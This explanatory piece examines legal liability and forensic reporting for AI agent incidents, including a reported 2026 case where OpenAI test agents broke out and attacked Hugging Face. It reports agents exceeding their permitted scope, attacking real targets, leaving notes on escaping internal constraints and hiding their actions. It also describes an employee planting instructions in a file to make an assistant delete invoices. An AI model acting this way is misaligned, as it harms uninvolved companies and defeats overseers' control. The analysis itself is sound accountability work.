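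## From the model's conduct to the people and companies responsible

Suppose the provider's records confirm the confession in the contractor's case, and everyone accepts that model M attacked the software project knowing it was real. The people whose passwords it sent away still can't sue M. AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission points out, so M can't owe anyone damages. If anyone pays damages, it will be a person or an organisation, usually because of something they did or failed to do.

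The finding doesn't excuse anyone either. When a careless employee leaves a shop unlocked and a thief empties it, courts sometimes hold only the thief responsible, because his free choice came between the carelessness and the loss. A company could try the same argument about an agent that acted deliberately. But the rule concerns human choices, and it generally fails even for those if the careless party was supposed to guard against that very act. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a software company's lawyer, who compares an AI developer to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. What the tiger intended is beside the point. (US law is actually harder on tiger owners, who are usually liable even if they locked the cage.)

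In the invoice case, if the vendor left out the confirmation step its contract required, it broke the contract, whether the assistant thought the invoices were duplicates or knew they were the only copies. If the vendor supplied the step and the accounting firm switched it off, the vendor has a good defense, whatever the assistant believed.

### Propositions about people

Fault mostly depends on what each party knew, what it controlled, what it could have foreseen and what it failed to prevent. For the invoice case, assume that the vendor also hired a testing firm before launch. The propositions might be:

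| Party | Knew | Controlled | Could foresee | Failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model sometimes deleted files without asking | Training, and warnings to customers | Vendors would connect the model to live data | It gave vendors no warning |
| Operator (the vendor) | Clients kept original records on the server | The assistant's permissions | A clean-up might reach the invoices | It left out the confirmation step |
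| Evaluator (the testing firm) | The assistant had deleted a protected file in one test | Which tests it ran and what it reported | The vendor would rely on its report | It left the failed test out of the report |
| User (the accounting firm) | It had no backup | Its instructions and its backups | The assistant might misread "tidy up the server" | It didn't make a backup |

Each entry needs its own alternative explanation. For the failed test, perhaps the testing firm reported it and the vendor ignored the report. A copy of the report would distinguish between the two explanations. Most of the evidence will be in contracts, emails, test results and meeting minutes, not in the transcript.

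The developer and the vendor can both be at fault, and a court can divide the damages between them.

The word "knew" also needs care when applied to a company. A security alert proves that the company's software detected something, but it's weaker evidence that an engineer understood the alert, and weaker still that anyone with authority to stop the work heard about it.

One organisation can have several of these roles. OpenAI trained and ran the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it also designed the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, Anthropic trained the model, but the institute controlled the internet access and had switched off some of the filters. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford describes a "shell game" in which the designer, deployer, client and user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Asking each party four specific questions makes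 that answer harder to give.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that inquiries into the Hugging Face attack should begin with management's decisions and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. Many inquiries, they say, begin instead by asking why the model behaved as it did, although a model's outputs result from human decisions and don't reflect any intent or knowledge of its own. They argue that starting with the model makes the attack look new and mysterious, which lets a company say that nobody could have anticipated it. Investigators who do so "risk building the company's defense for it".

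They support this with a timeline of 64 days, drawn mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI observed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Left the agents running |
| June 27 | An alert about agents probing its research network | Staff advised that the run could continue |
| July 5 | Somebody had gained administrator access to the shared software repository | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7 |
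| July 19–20 | Another alert, then confirmation that its models had taken part in the attack | Shut down the research models on July 23, and found one still running on July 29 |

The decision to resume on July 7 looks the most damaging. OpenAI knew by then that somebody had taken over part of its infrastructure, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. To judge how blameworthy the decision was, an investigator would need to know whether the staff involved understood that agents were responsible, and whether they thought the fixes were enough.

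The June entry is less damaging to OpenAI than it first appears. Nguyen and colleagues describe the board in that entry as the one on which 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages, but Wijk and colleagues date that board to July 8. In June, OpenAI could have seen agents leaving each other messages, but not yet on that scale.

A California statute, AB 316, limits the defence that worries Nguyen and colleagues. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a company can argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do what it did. Calling the agent rogue makes that argument sound more plausible.

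In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further and argue that the system did exactly what its makers built it to do. If a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces the rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result.

That seems to misdescribe the agents' instructions. KQED says OpenAI told the models to hack but not "to leave the building". The setting doesn't explain everything either, because some models rarely or never attacked in the same scenarios during the follow-up tests of Mythos 5's conduct. Training probably accounts for much of the difference. But a company chooses the training too, so a finding that the model was disposed to break rules still leads back to that company, through its training decisions rather than the instructions or setting.

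### Why the model's behaviour still matters

Nobody can say what a company should have foreseen without evidence of how its models behave. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested treating a missing precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. US courts don't apply this mechanically, but it shows where a model's behaviour comes in.

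Suppose the invoice vendor's assistant does 10,000 clean-ups a year and destroys somebody's only copies in 0.2% of them, at an average cost of $30,000. The expected loss is $600,000 a year. If a confirmation step costs $50,000 a year and prevents nearly all of this, leaving it out was negligent by Hand's test. If the rate were one in a million, the expected loss would be $300 a year, and the vendor could reasonably have skipped the step. (These figures are invented.)

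The same rate helps show what the vendor could have known. If the rate is 0.2%, the chance that 1,000 realistic tests would include at least one such deletion is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 100 tests, it is 18%. An investigator can therefore estimate the rate after the incident and calculate how likely reasonable testing would have been to reveal the problem. She has to estimate the rate from ordinary clean-ups, because replays that start just before the deletion will greatly overstate it.

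Earlier misbehaviour is more direct evidence. Platformer quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One of Reuters' sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters relied on unnamed people and couldn't establish a link to the Hugging Face attack. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. All of these reports concern how models behave, and if they are accurate, they are strong evidence against the claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

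The right remedy also depends on how the agents behaved. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson of the attack is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. If the panel is right, a court order that only required OpenAI to seal its test environment would leave the agents' disposition unchanged, and they could act the same way in another environment with a security gap.

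Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right about where an inquiry into liability should start, but the inquiry should also cover the agents' behaviour. An investigator can avoid much of the trouble by reporting that "the agents recognised that the target was out of scope" without adding that they went rogue.

### The California suit and other inquiries

Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The states that have made public statements have mostly focused on the company. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states on August 4 and, in announcing the coalition's action, said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. The Alabama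 Attorney General (2026) announced an investigation into OpenAI and Sam Altman, including a subpoena about a lack of oversight and safeguards.

California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Its argument has four parts:

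- OpenAI knew that its models were unpredictable and could act destructively and deceptively to complete a task.
- It left out or removed safeguards when training and testing them.
- The test environment was flawed and exploitable.
- In the preceding weeks, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's systems.

The first part depends on behavioural evidence that critics of the "rogue" framing would put second. In the last part, "ignored" and "missed" are different accusations, because a company that ignored a warning knew about it, while one that missed it may only have been negligent. The internal records should show which happened. The complaint makes its factual claims "on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but hasn't yet proved them.

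The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and neither claim requires it to prove that an agent intended anything. The nuisance claim may well depend on what OpenAI knew. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against lead paint makers, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The undisclosed incidents support the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, but only those that happened before the attack help show that it was foreseeable.

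California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would probably matter more.

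In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This claim may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes the attack sound more foreseeable, because it implies that OpenAI already knew about the problem.

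The attack also showed that reporting rules may not produce the evidence needed to judge liability. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Much of the evidence about what a company knew may therefore reach the public only through subpoenas and lawsuits.

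### Why criminal charges are difficult

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker of the Associated Press that there was no sign the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He thought it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intention to the company.

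US courts attribute employees' intentions to a company when the employees act within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. But an AI agent isn't legally an employee. Prosecutors would have to find a person at the company with the required state of mind, and even strong evidence that 700 agents knew they were out of scope wouldn't show that any person there had it.

Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, said that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The hacking statute may be difficult to use this way, because its provision on recklessly causing damage still requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. A message from an engineer saying that the agents would certainly break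 into other companies, and that the tests should go ahead anyway, would affect the legal position much more than another month of replays.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can presume the defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. A finding that an assistant knowingly destroyed files would be useful as evidence that it wasn't as safe as people were entitled to expect.

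However, neither the accounting firm nor Hugging Face could recover its losses under the directive, because only individuals can claim and it excludes property and data used for business purposes. It also covers only products that have been put on the market or into service, and the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack arguably had not been. Businesses have to rely on contracts and each country's rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

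The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI. The UN panel's full brief, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, names three difficulties with applying ordinary civil liability to advanced AI: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues think existing liability for corporate misconduct is enough to act on.

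### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. He argued that it is fair to blame people for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it. The makers of a learning machine give up some of that control, because its behaviour depends on what it learns. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued similarly that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the weapon.

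People can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular event. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI could have expected that agents with impossible tasks and a way onto the internet might attack something, even though nobody there could have predicted that an agent would find Hugging Face credentials on July 10. Someone who releases a system knowing that it's unpredictable has at least foreseen the unpredictability, and they had full control over whether to release it.

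Another reply separates blame from liability. The EU directive makes manufacturers pay for defective products even if nobody is to blame, so victims can be compensated even where the responsibility gap is real. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a private suit on another matter, similarly claims strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, along with negligence. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that compensation may not satisfy people, because they often want to find someone who deserves punishment. He called this a retribution gap.

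Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean asking them to explain themselves or to change what they do, and people can demand both of a company that didn't foresee the harm. This seems right, although Tigard removes the gap partly by requiring less for responsibility than Matthias did.

The gap probably exists in some cases. If the invoice assistant destroys the only copy of a file once in a million clean-ups, even 1,000 careful tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A vendor that ran those tests, warned its clients and added a confirmation step may have done nothing wrong. But ordinary machines have always caused accidents of this kind, and the usual remedy is insurance or strict liability. The Hugging Face case involved several warnings and a decision to carry on, so the argument for a gap is weak there.

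### Blaming the AI

A company may blame its AI system for the company's own failing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. When he brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him.

An individual can also try to blame the AI. In the invoice case, an employee who deleted the files himself could say that the assistant did it. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) connects a related tactic, dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated, with the older "Trojan horse defence". In that defence, the accused says that malicious software, or somebody controlling it, used his computer to commit the crime.

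The forensic evidence differed in two British cases from 2003. Prosecutors accused Julian Green of possessing illegal images, but he went free after a defence expert found 11 Trojans on his computer. Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disabled computers at the Port of Houston, accepted that the attack came from his machine but blamed a Trojan. Prosecution experts found no trace of one. Caffrey said it could have deleted itself, and the jury acquitted him.

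Finding malware on a suspect's computer, or finding none, can be weaker evidence than it looks, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 30% of home computers contain malware anyway, and an expert would find some in 95% of cases where malware was responsible. Finding it then has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3, in favour of the defence. Suppose also that a Trojan that committed the act would erase itself completely 20% of the time, and that a search of a computer without one would find nothing 99% of the time. Finding nothing then has an LR of 0.99 / 0.20, or about 5, in favour of the prosecution. An expert could strengthen either finding by checking whether the malware was capable of the act and was running at the time.

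A claim that an AI agent did it should usually be easier to check than a claim that a Trojan did, because the provider may hold a record that the accused couldn't reach. If the provider's records are nearly complete and show no sign that the assistant ran the script, that could count against the employee's story by about 50 to 1, much as a missing log entry counted against the claim that the developer's model wrote it. If the agent ran entirely on the employee's own computer, the provider has no record, and investigators face nearly the same problem as when they search for a Trojan that may have deleted itself.

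A more careful employee would get the assistant to delete the invoices. He could put an instruction in a file he knew it would read, and afterwards say that it had gone rogue. The provider's log would show that the assistant ran the script, so investigators would need to find out who wrote the file and when, and replay the task without it to see how often the assistant still deletes the invoices. If it rarely does, the file probably prompted the deletion, though somebody other than the employee could have planted it.

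If investigators can show that the employee planted it for this purpose, the assistant's beliefs about the invoices won't help him. US federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act as if he had done it himself, and English law has long treated a person who works through an innocent agent in much the same way.

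## Reporting the finding without overstating it

What an investigator writes will largely determine whether the vendor pays for the lost invoices or the employee goes on trial for deleting them. Most of the people making those decisions will never read the transcript, so they can't correct a claim that goes beyond the evidence. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline on such reports for all forensic disciplines, and most of it also applies to AI incidents.

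### The parts of a report

ENFSI wants a report to set out the propositions, the items the examiner received and examined, the significant findings, the background information she relied on, and a warning that new information may change the conclusion. An AI investigator needs a set of these for each level, because the evidence may be strong at one level and weak at the next. In the contractor's case, after the provider's log showed that model M wrote the code, the set for the intent level might read:

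| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Did M know that the software project was real? |
| Propositions | M wrote and submitted the code knowing that the project was real, or it did so taking the project for part of an exercise |
| Finding | An entry in the contractor's records states that the project is real and that M must hide the change |
| Assumptions | Nobody altered the entry. M would write such an entry 20% of the time if it knew, and 0.5% of the time if it didn't |
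| LR | 40 in favour of M having known |
| Not examined | The provider's full copy of M's output, and replays of M in exercises |
| What would change this | If the provider's complete copy lacks the entry, the finding disappears. If M writes such entries in 2% of exercises, the LR falls to 10 |

The row on what nobody examined is the easiest to leave out. Under the ENFSI guideline, an examiner who can't access relevant items must make clear how this limits her conclusions. For an AI incident, this includes explaining the effect of any limits a company set on which records she could see or which questions she could investigate.

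ENFSI also tells laboratories to label the evaluation section, so that readers don't confuse it with a list of possible explanations or a plain description of results. An investigator without hard numbers can still follow the same layout by roughly estimating how probable the findings are under each proposition.

### Rewriting one overstated sentence

"The model deliberately attacked the company" is a natural headline for what Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's testing, when it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic's published evidence supports a longer and less dramatic set of sentences:

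| Level | Supportable sentence | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Opus 4.7 was the model in all four runs | Nobody has suggested another model |
| Activity | It attacked a real company's systems during an exercise against a fictional company | Its operators told it to attack the real company |
| Intent (reality) | It took the company to be real | It took the company to be simulated |
| Intent (permission) | It probably assumed that the exercise allowed the attack | It knew that it had no permission |
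| Intent (purpose) | Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task | It wanted to harm the company for some other reason |
| Responsibility | The operators had left the internet connection open by mistake | The operators had opened the connection on purpose |

Many readers would take "deliberately" to mean that the model knew it was doing something forbidden, but the evidence suggests it did not. In replays, Opus 4.7 never continued the attack once the operator had prohibited it. A model that had known all along might also have stopped then, so the evidence only supports saying that Opus 4.7 probably did not know.

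### Errors that carry a finding too far

Suppose a monitoring system flags 50% of deliberate deletions and 1% of accidental ones. It flags the deletion of the invoices, and an investigator reports a 99% chance that the assistant acted deliberately. She has confused the chance that an accidental deletion is flagged with the chance that a flagged deletion was accidental. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. If one deletion in 1,000 is deliberate, the likelihood ratio of 50 (50% divided by 1%) gives only about a 5% probability that this one was deliberate. The sign of this error is a report that gives a percentage for what the model did or thought but no prior odds. She could safely have written that the system is 50 times as likely to flag a deliberate deletion as an accidental one.

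*Evaluating Forensic DNA evidence* (Meakin, Kokshoorn and colleagues, 2020) describes two errors that come from applying a figure to a higher level of the hierarchy than the one it was calculated for. In the source level fallacy, an examiner treats strong evidence about whose DNA it is as equally strong evidence about whose blood it is. In the activity level fallacy, she treats evidence about where a trace came from as evidence about what somebody did. She may still use the DNA figure for the blood in some cases, such as a pool of blood that contains a single profile, but she must state her assumptions and say that she will need to re-evaluate the findings if anyone contests those assumptions.

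An AI investigator would commit the source level fallacy by writing that "the firm's assistant wrote the script" on the basis of the classifier's likelihood ratio of 15 for the developer's model. Other customers use the same model, and the classifier can't tell their copies apart. A sentence may contain this error if it names a copy, an account or a product but cites a number calculated for a model. The word "confirmed" can also overstate a finding. Meakin and colleagues point out that a blood test widely described as confirmatory for human blood also reacts to blood from ferrets and higher primates. Likewise, a log match confirms that the model composed the script only if nobody had pasted the script into its input.

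A writer commits the activity level fallacy by changing the verb in a finding while keeping its number. For example, the log match had an LR of 4,900 for the developer's model having written the script, but a careless summary might attach that number to the claim that the assistant deleted the invoices. People make the same mistake when they move from conduct to intent, though that version has no standard name. The sign of it is an adverb such as "knowingly" that no separate finding supports.

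An investigator may also move down a level because she lacks the data for the harder question. ENFSI describes a suspect who has a lot of the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from innocent social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so an enormous LR on that point doesn't help, and a court could mistake it for extremely strong evidence of an assault. Slides from a NIST workshop add that a small LR at the activity level can be worth more than a large one at the source level.

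Investigators can also write a proposition to fit the results. Suppose one notices in a transcript that the assistant checked the time twice before deleting the invoices, and proposes that it "waited until the staff had gone home". An honest assistant would check the time twice in only 2% of transcripts, so the investigator reports an LR of up to 50. But if he would have found any of 50 such oddities equally suspicious, and each has an independent 2% chance of appearing, then 64% of an honest assistant's transcripts contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The LR for finding at least one is therefore at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. A proposition written this way contains a detail that nobody could have known before reading the transcript. When the results are already known, ENFSI's remedy is to ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to work out what to expect under each proposition.

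A weak alternative also inflates the LR. The classifier's LR of 50 came from comparing the developer's model with other models doing similar tasks. 30% of the scripts by the developer's model get the same score as the deletion script. If only 0.01% of random code from the internet gets that score, an investigator could use random code as the alternative and report an LR of 3,000. Morrison (2017) gives the example of a blond offender and a blond suspect, where the match is much weaker evidence if the relevant population is Stockholm's than if it is Beijing's. A reader should be suspicious if nobody in the dispute would put forward the alternative, or if the report doesn't explain where the comparison samples came from. ENFSI warns that "he has nothing to do with it" is the sort of alternative that might maximise the LR.

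It is easy to count the same trace more than once when AI systems help with the analysis. Suppose M's entry about the real project sets off a monitor, and an AI reviewer then writes in its summary that M knew the project was real. An investigator who treats the entry, the alert and the summary as three findings, each with an LR of 40, gets a combined LR of 64,000, even though all three rest on the same sentence. To check for this, she can ask how many of her findings would disappear if one record were deleted.

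The last error is to forget how many transcripts were searched to find the incident. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a database of 100,000 guns, all equally likely to be the right one. If a comparison gives one of them a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the odds that it is the right gun are still only about 1 to 10. AI companies search far larger collections. Suppose a suspicious pattern appears in every transcript of a real break-in and in one innocent transcript in a million. A scan the size of Anthropic's, which covered about 481 million transcripts, would turn up about 481 innocent ones. If there were also four real break-ins, fewer than 1% of the hits would be genuine.

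The search doesn't change the likelihood ratio of a million, but it means each transcript starts with very low prior odds. If a victim's complaint had led investigators straight to one transcript, the prior odds would be much higher. The report should therefore state how the incident came to light, how many transcripts investigators searched, and how many hits they found. Omitting the number of transcripts searched is a sign of this error.

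### Verbal scales

Many readers prefer words to numbers. ENFSI accepts either or both, on the condition that the examiner picks the words to suit the LR and not the other way round. The report must also indicate the LR's order of magnitude. Forensic providers in the UK and Ireland published a widely used scale in 2009:

| LR | Support for the proposition over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited |
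| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
| Above 1 million | Extremely strong |

If the LR is below 1, the examiner inverts it and uses the same words to describe support for the alternative. On this scale, the log match in the invoice case gives strong support to the claim that the developer's model wrote the script, and M's entry gives moderate support to the claim that M knew the project was real.

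The bands lose information. LRs of 11 and 99 are both "moderate", but two independent findings with LRs of 11 combine to 121 ("moderately strong"), while two with LRs of 99 combine to 9,801 ("strong"). Lund and Iyer point out that readers can't multiply prior odds by a phrase.

Readers can also misread the words used to describe the strength of evidence. The psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that people tended to treat weak verbal support for the prosecution as evidence for the defence. The NIST slides list other misreadings, such as dismissing any finding in a low category, or calling a finding weak because a report in an unrelated case had a higher likelihood ratio.

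"High confidence", a common phrase in reports on cyberattacks, belongs to a different kind of scale, one that describes how probable the proposition is and so includes prior odds that the reader can't see. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises forensic labels such as "probable identification", which grade the conclusion in the same way and have never been calibrated. The grades in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial assistant example have this problem too. An investigator who wants to write "high confidence" should also give her prior odds and her LR.

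### Can an investigator hand over her LR?

A regulator who reads that the LR is 40 may simply multiply her own prior odds by 40. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, argue that she shouldn't, developing an objection they first made in 2017. Bayes' rule describes how one person's beliefs should change. It connects the expert's LR with the expert's odds, and the regulator's LR with the regulator's odds, but it doesn't support a mixture of the two:

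regulator's posterior odds = regulator's prior odds × expert's LR

The expert's likelihood ratio (LR) depends on choices that the regulator might not have made. She should treat the expert's opinion as new evidence and ask how likely this expert would be to report an LR of 40 if M knew, and how likely if M didn't.

This can make a large difference. In one of their examples, an expert declares that two samples come from the same source. The recipient has no data on his accuracy and assumes only that he says this more often when it is true than when it is false. If she considers every pair of rates consistent with this equally likely, he says it on average 2/3 of the time when it is true and 1/3 of the time when it is false, so his identification has a likelihood ratio of just 2 for her.

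The expert could then show her test results in which he reported a shared source for 95% of the samples that had one and 5% of those that didn't. On the same assumptions, her likelihood ratio would be about 10 after 20 tests of each kind and about 16 after 100, and it would approach 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 as the number of tests grew.

To show how the LR varies, Lund and Iyer propose that the expert arrange sets of assumptions from strictest to loosest, in what they call a lattice, and calculate the range of LRs that each set allows. The ranges widen as the assumptions loosen, so they call the result an uncertainty pyramid. They tried this on a textbook example about glass, using measurements of 2,269 windows and of 49 fragments from a single window. The textbook assumes that measurements of fragments from one window follow a bell curve. Other curves also fit the data acceptably, and the choice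 of curve substantially changed the LR.

The classifier's result for the deletion script could be set out in this way. The only alternatives here are independently trained models and fine-tuned variants of the developer's model:

| Assumed share of fine-tuned variants among the alternatives | Range of LRs |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Up to 10% | 12 to 50 |
| Up to 50% | 2.9 to 50 |
| Any share | 1.5 to 50 |

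A reader can see at once that she needs to find out whether the developer lets customers fine-tune its model.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), who support LRs, call the objection a straw man in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*. They agree that jurors must form their own LRs, and say nobody has recommended otherwise. Jurors hear the expert explain her figure under cross-examination, then accept, reject or adjust it. Gittelson and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis good practice, but say experts already explore their assumptions in court. They fear the criticism will encourage a return to flat declarations of identity, and report that somebody raised the criticism in an Australian case 11 days after the first paper appeared.

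Morrison also calls the objection a straw man, but he agrees with Lund and Iyer that testing is important. He thinks a jury can rely on an expert's likelihood ratio if her method has performed well enough in tests on samples of known origin, under conditions like those of the case.

In a short commentary, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) rely on I. J. Good's argument for the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer rightly reply that Good was writing about a single judge weighing evidence for himself and explicitly excluded cases involving several people's probabilities.

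The straw man charge is also hard to support. Lund and Iyer quote Aitken and Nordgaard calling the transfer of an expert's likelihood ratio to a decision maker "an excellent method", and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) presents the mixed equation as the way a decision maker reaches her posterior odds.

Still, both sides want similar reports, in which the expert discloses her assumptions and tests how much they matter. They disagree mainly about whether her own LR should be the main result. That disagreement matters more for an AI agent's intent than for simple DNA profiles, where different reasonable methods would probably give similar answers. Nobody has shown how often investigators judge an agent's intent correctly. An investigator can still reasonably report the LR of 40, but she should print the 20% and the 0.5% beside it so that readers can substitute their own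 figures.

Companies could also test their investigators. To test attribution, a company could give them scripts whose authorship it already knows. Judgments of intent are harder to test, but researchers could give investigators a mixture of transcripts from ordinary models and from models they had trained to misbehave, such as the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to cheat. This would at least show whether investigators can recognise a disposition that researchers trained into a model.

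### When to report "inconclusive"

"Inconclusive" can mean that the findings fit both propositions equally well, that the investigator couldn't estimate the probabilities, or that she never got the records. Readers can't tell which, so she should always give the reason.

If the findings are equally probable under both propositions, the analyst should say so and report a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1, so that both sides know not to rely on the findings. The jurors at Barry George's first trial should have heard this about the particle in his pocket.

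An "inconclusive" result may also be evidence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that its LR, like that of any other decision, is the share of same-source comparisons that end this way divided by the share of different-source comparisons that do. Suppose a classifier returns "inconclusive" for 10% of scripts by the developer's model and 40% of scripts by other models. If it returns "inconclusive" for the deletion script, the LR is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so this result is four times as likely if another model wrote the script than if the developer's model did.

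"Inconclusive" is the right report when some reasonable assumptions put the LR above 1, others put it below 1, and the investigator can't yet narrow them. In the contractor's case, before the provider's log arrived, the LR for a knowing attack over planted records was 1.6, and changing one assumption at a time gave values from 0.4 to 16. The investigator could have written: "The finding is inconclusive because we don't know how often someone planting records would include a confession. The provider's log could settle whether M wrote the code."

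When one party offers no alternative, ENFSI lets the examiner adopt a reasonable one on that party's behalf, as long as she says that a different alternative could change the result. If nobody can formulate an alternative, she can describe the findings but must state that she isn't reporting on their value.

Each verdict should answer only one question. In the contractor's case, it would cover only what M knew once the log had arrived. A company that fears the answer may be willing to leave a question open, so readers should check whether anyone asked for the record that could have settled it.
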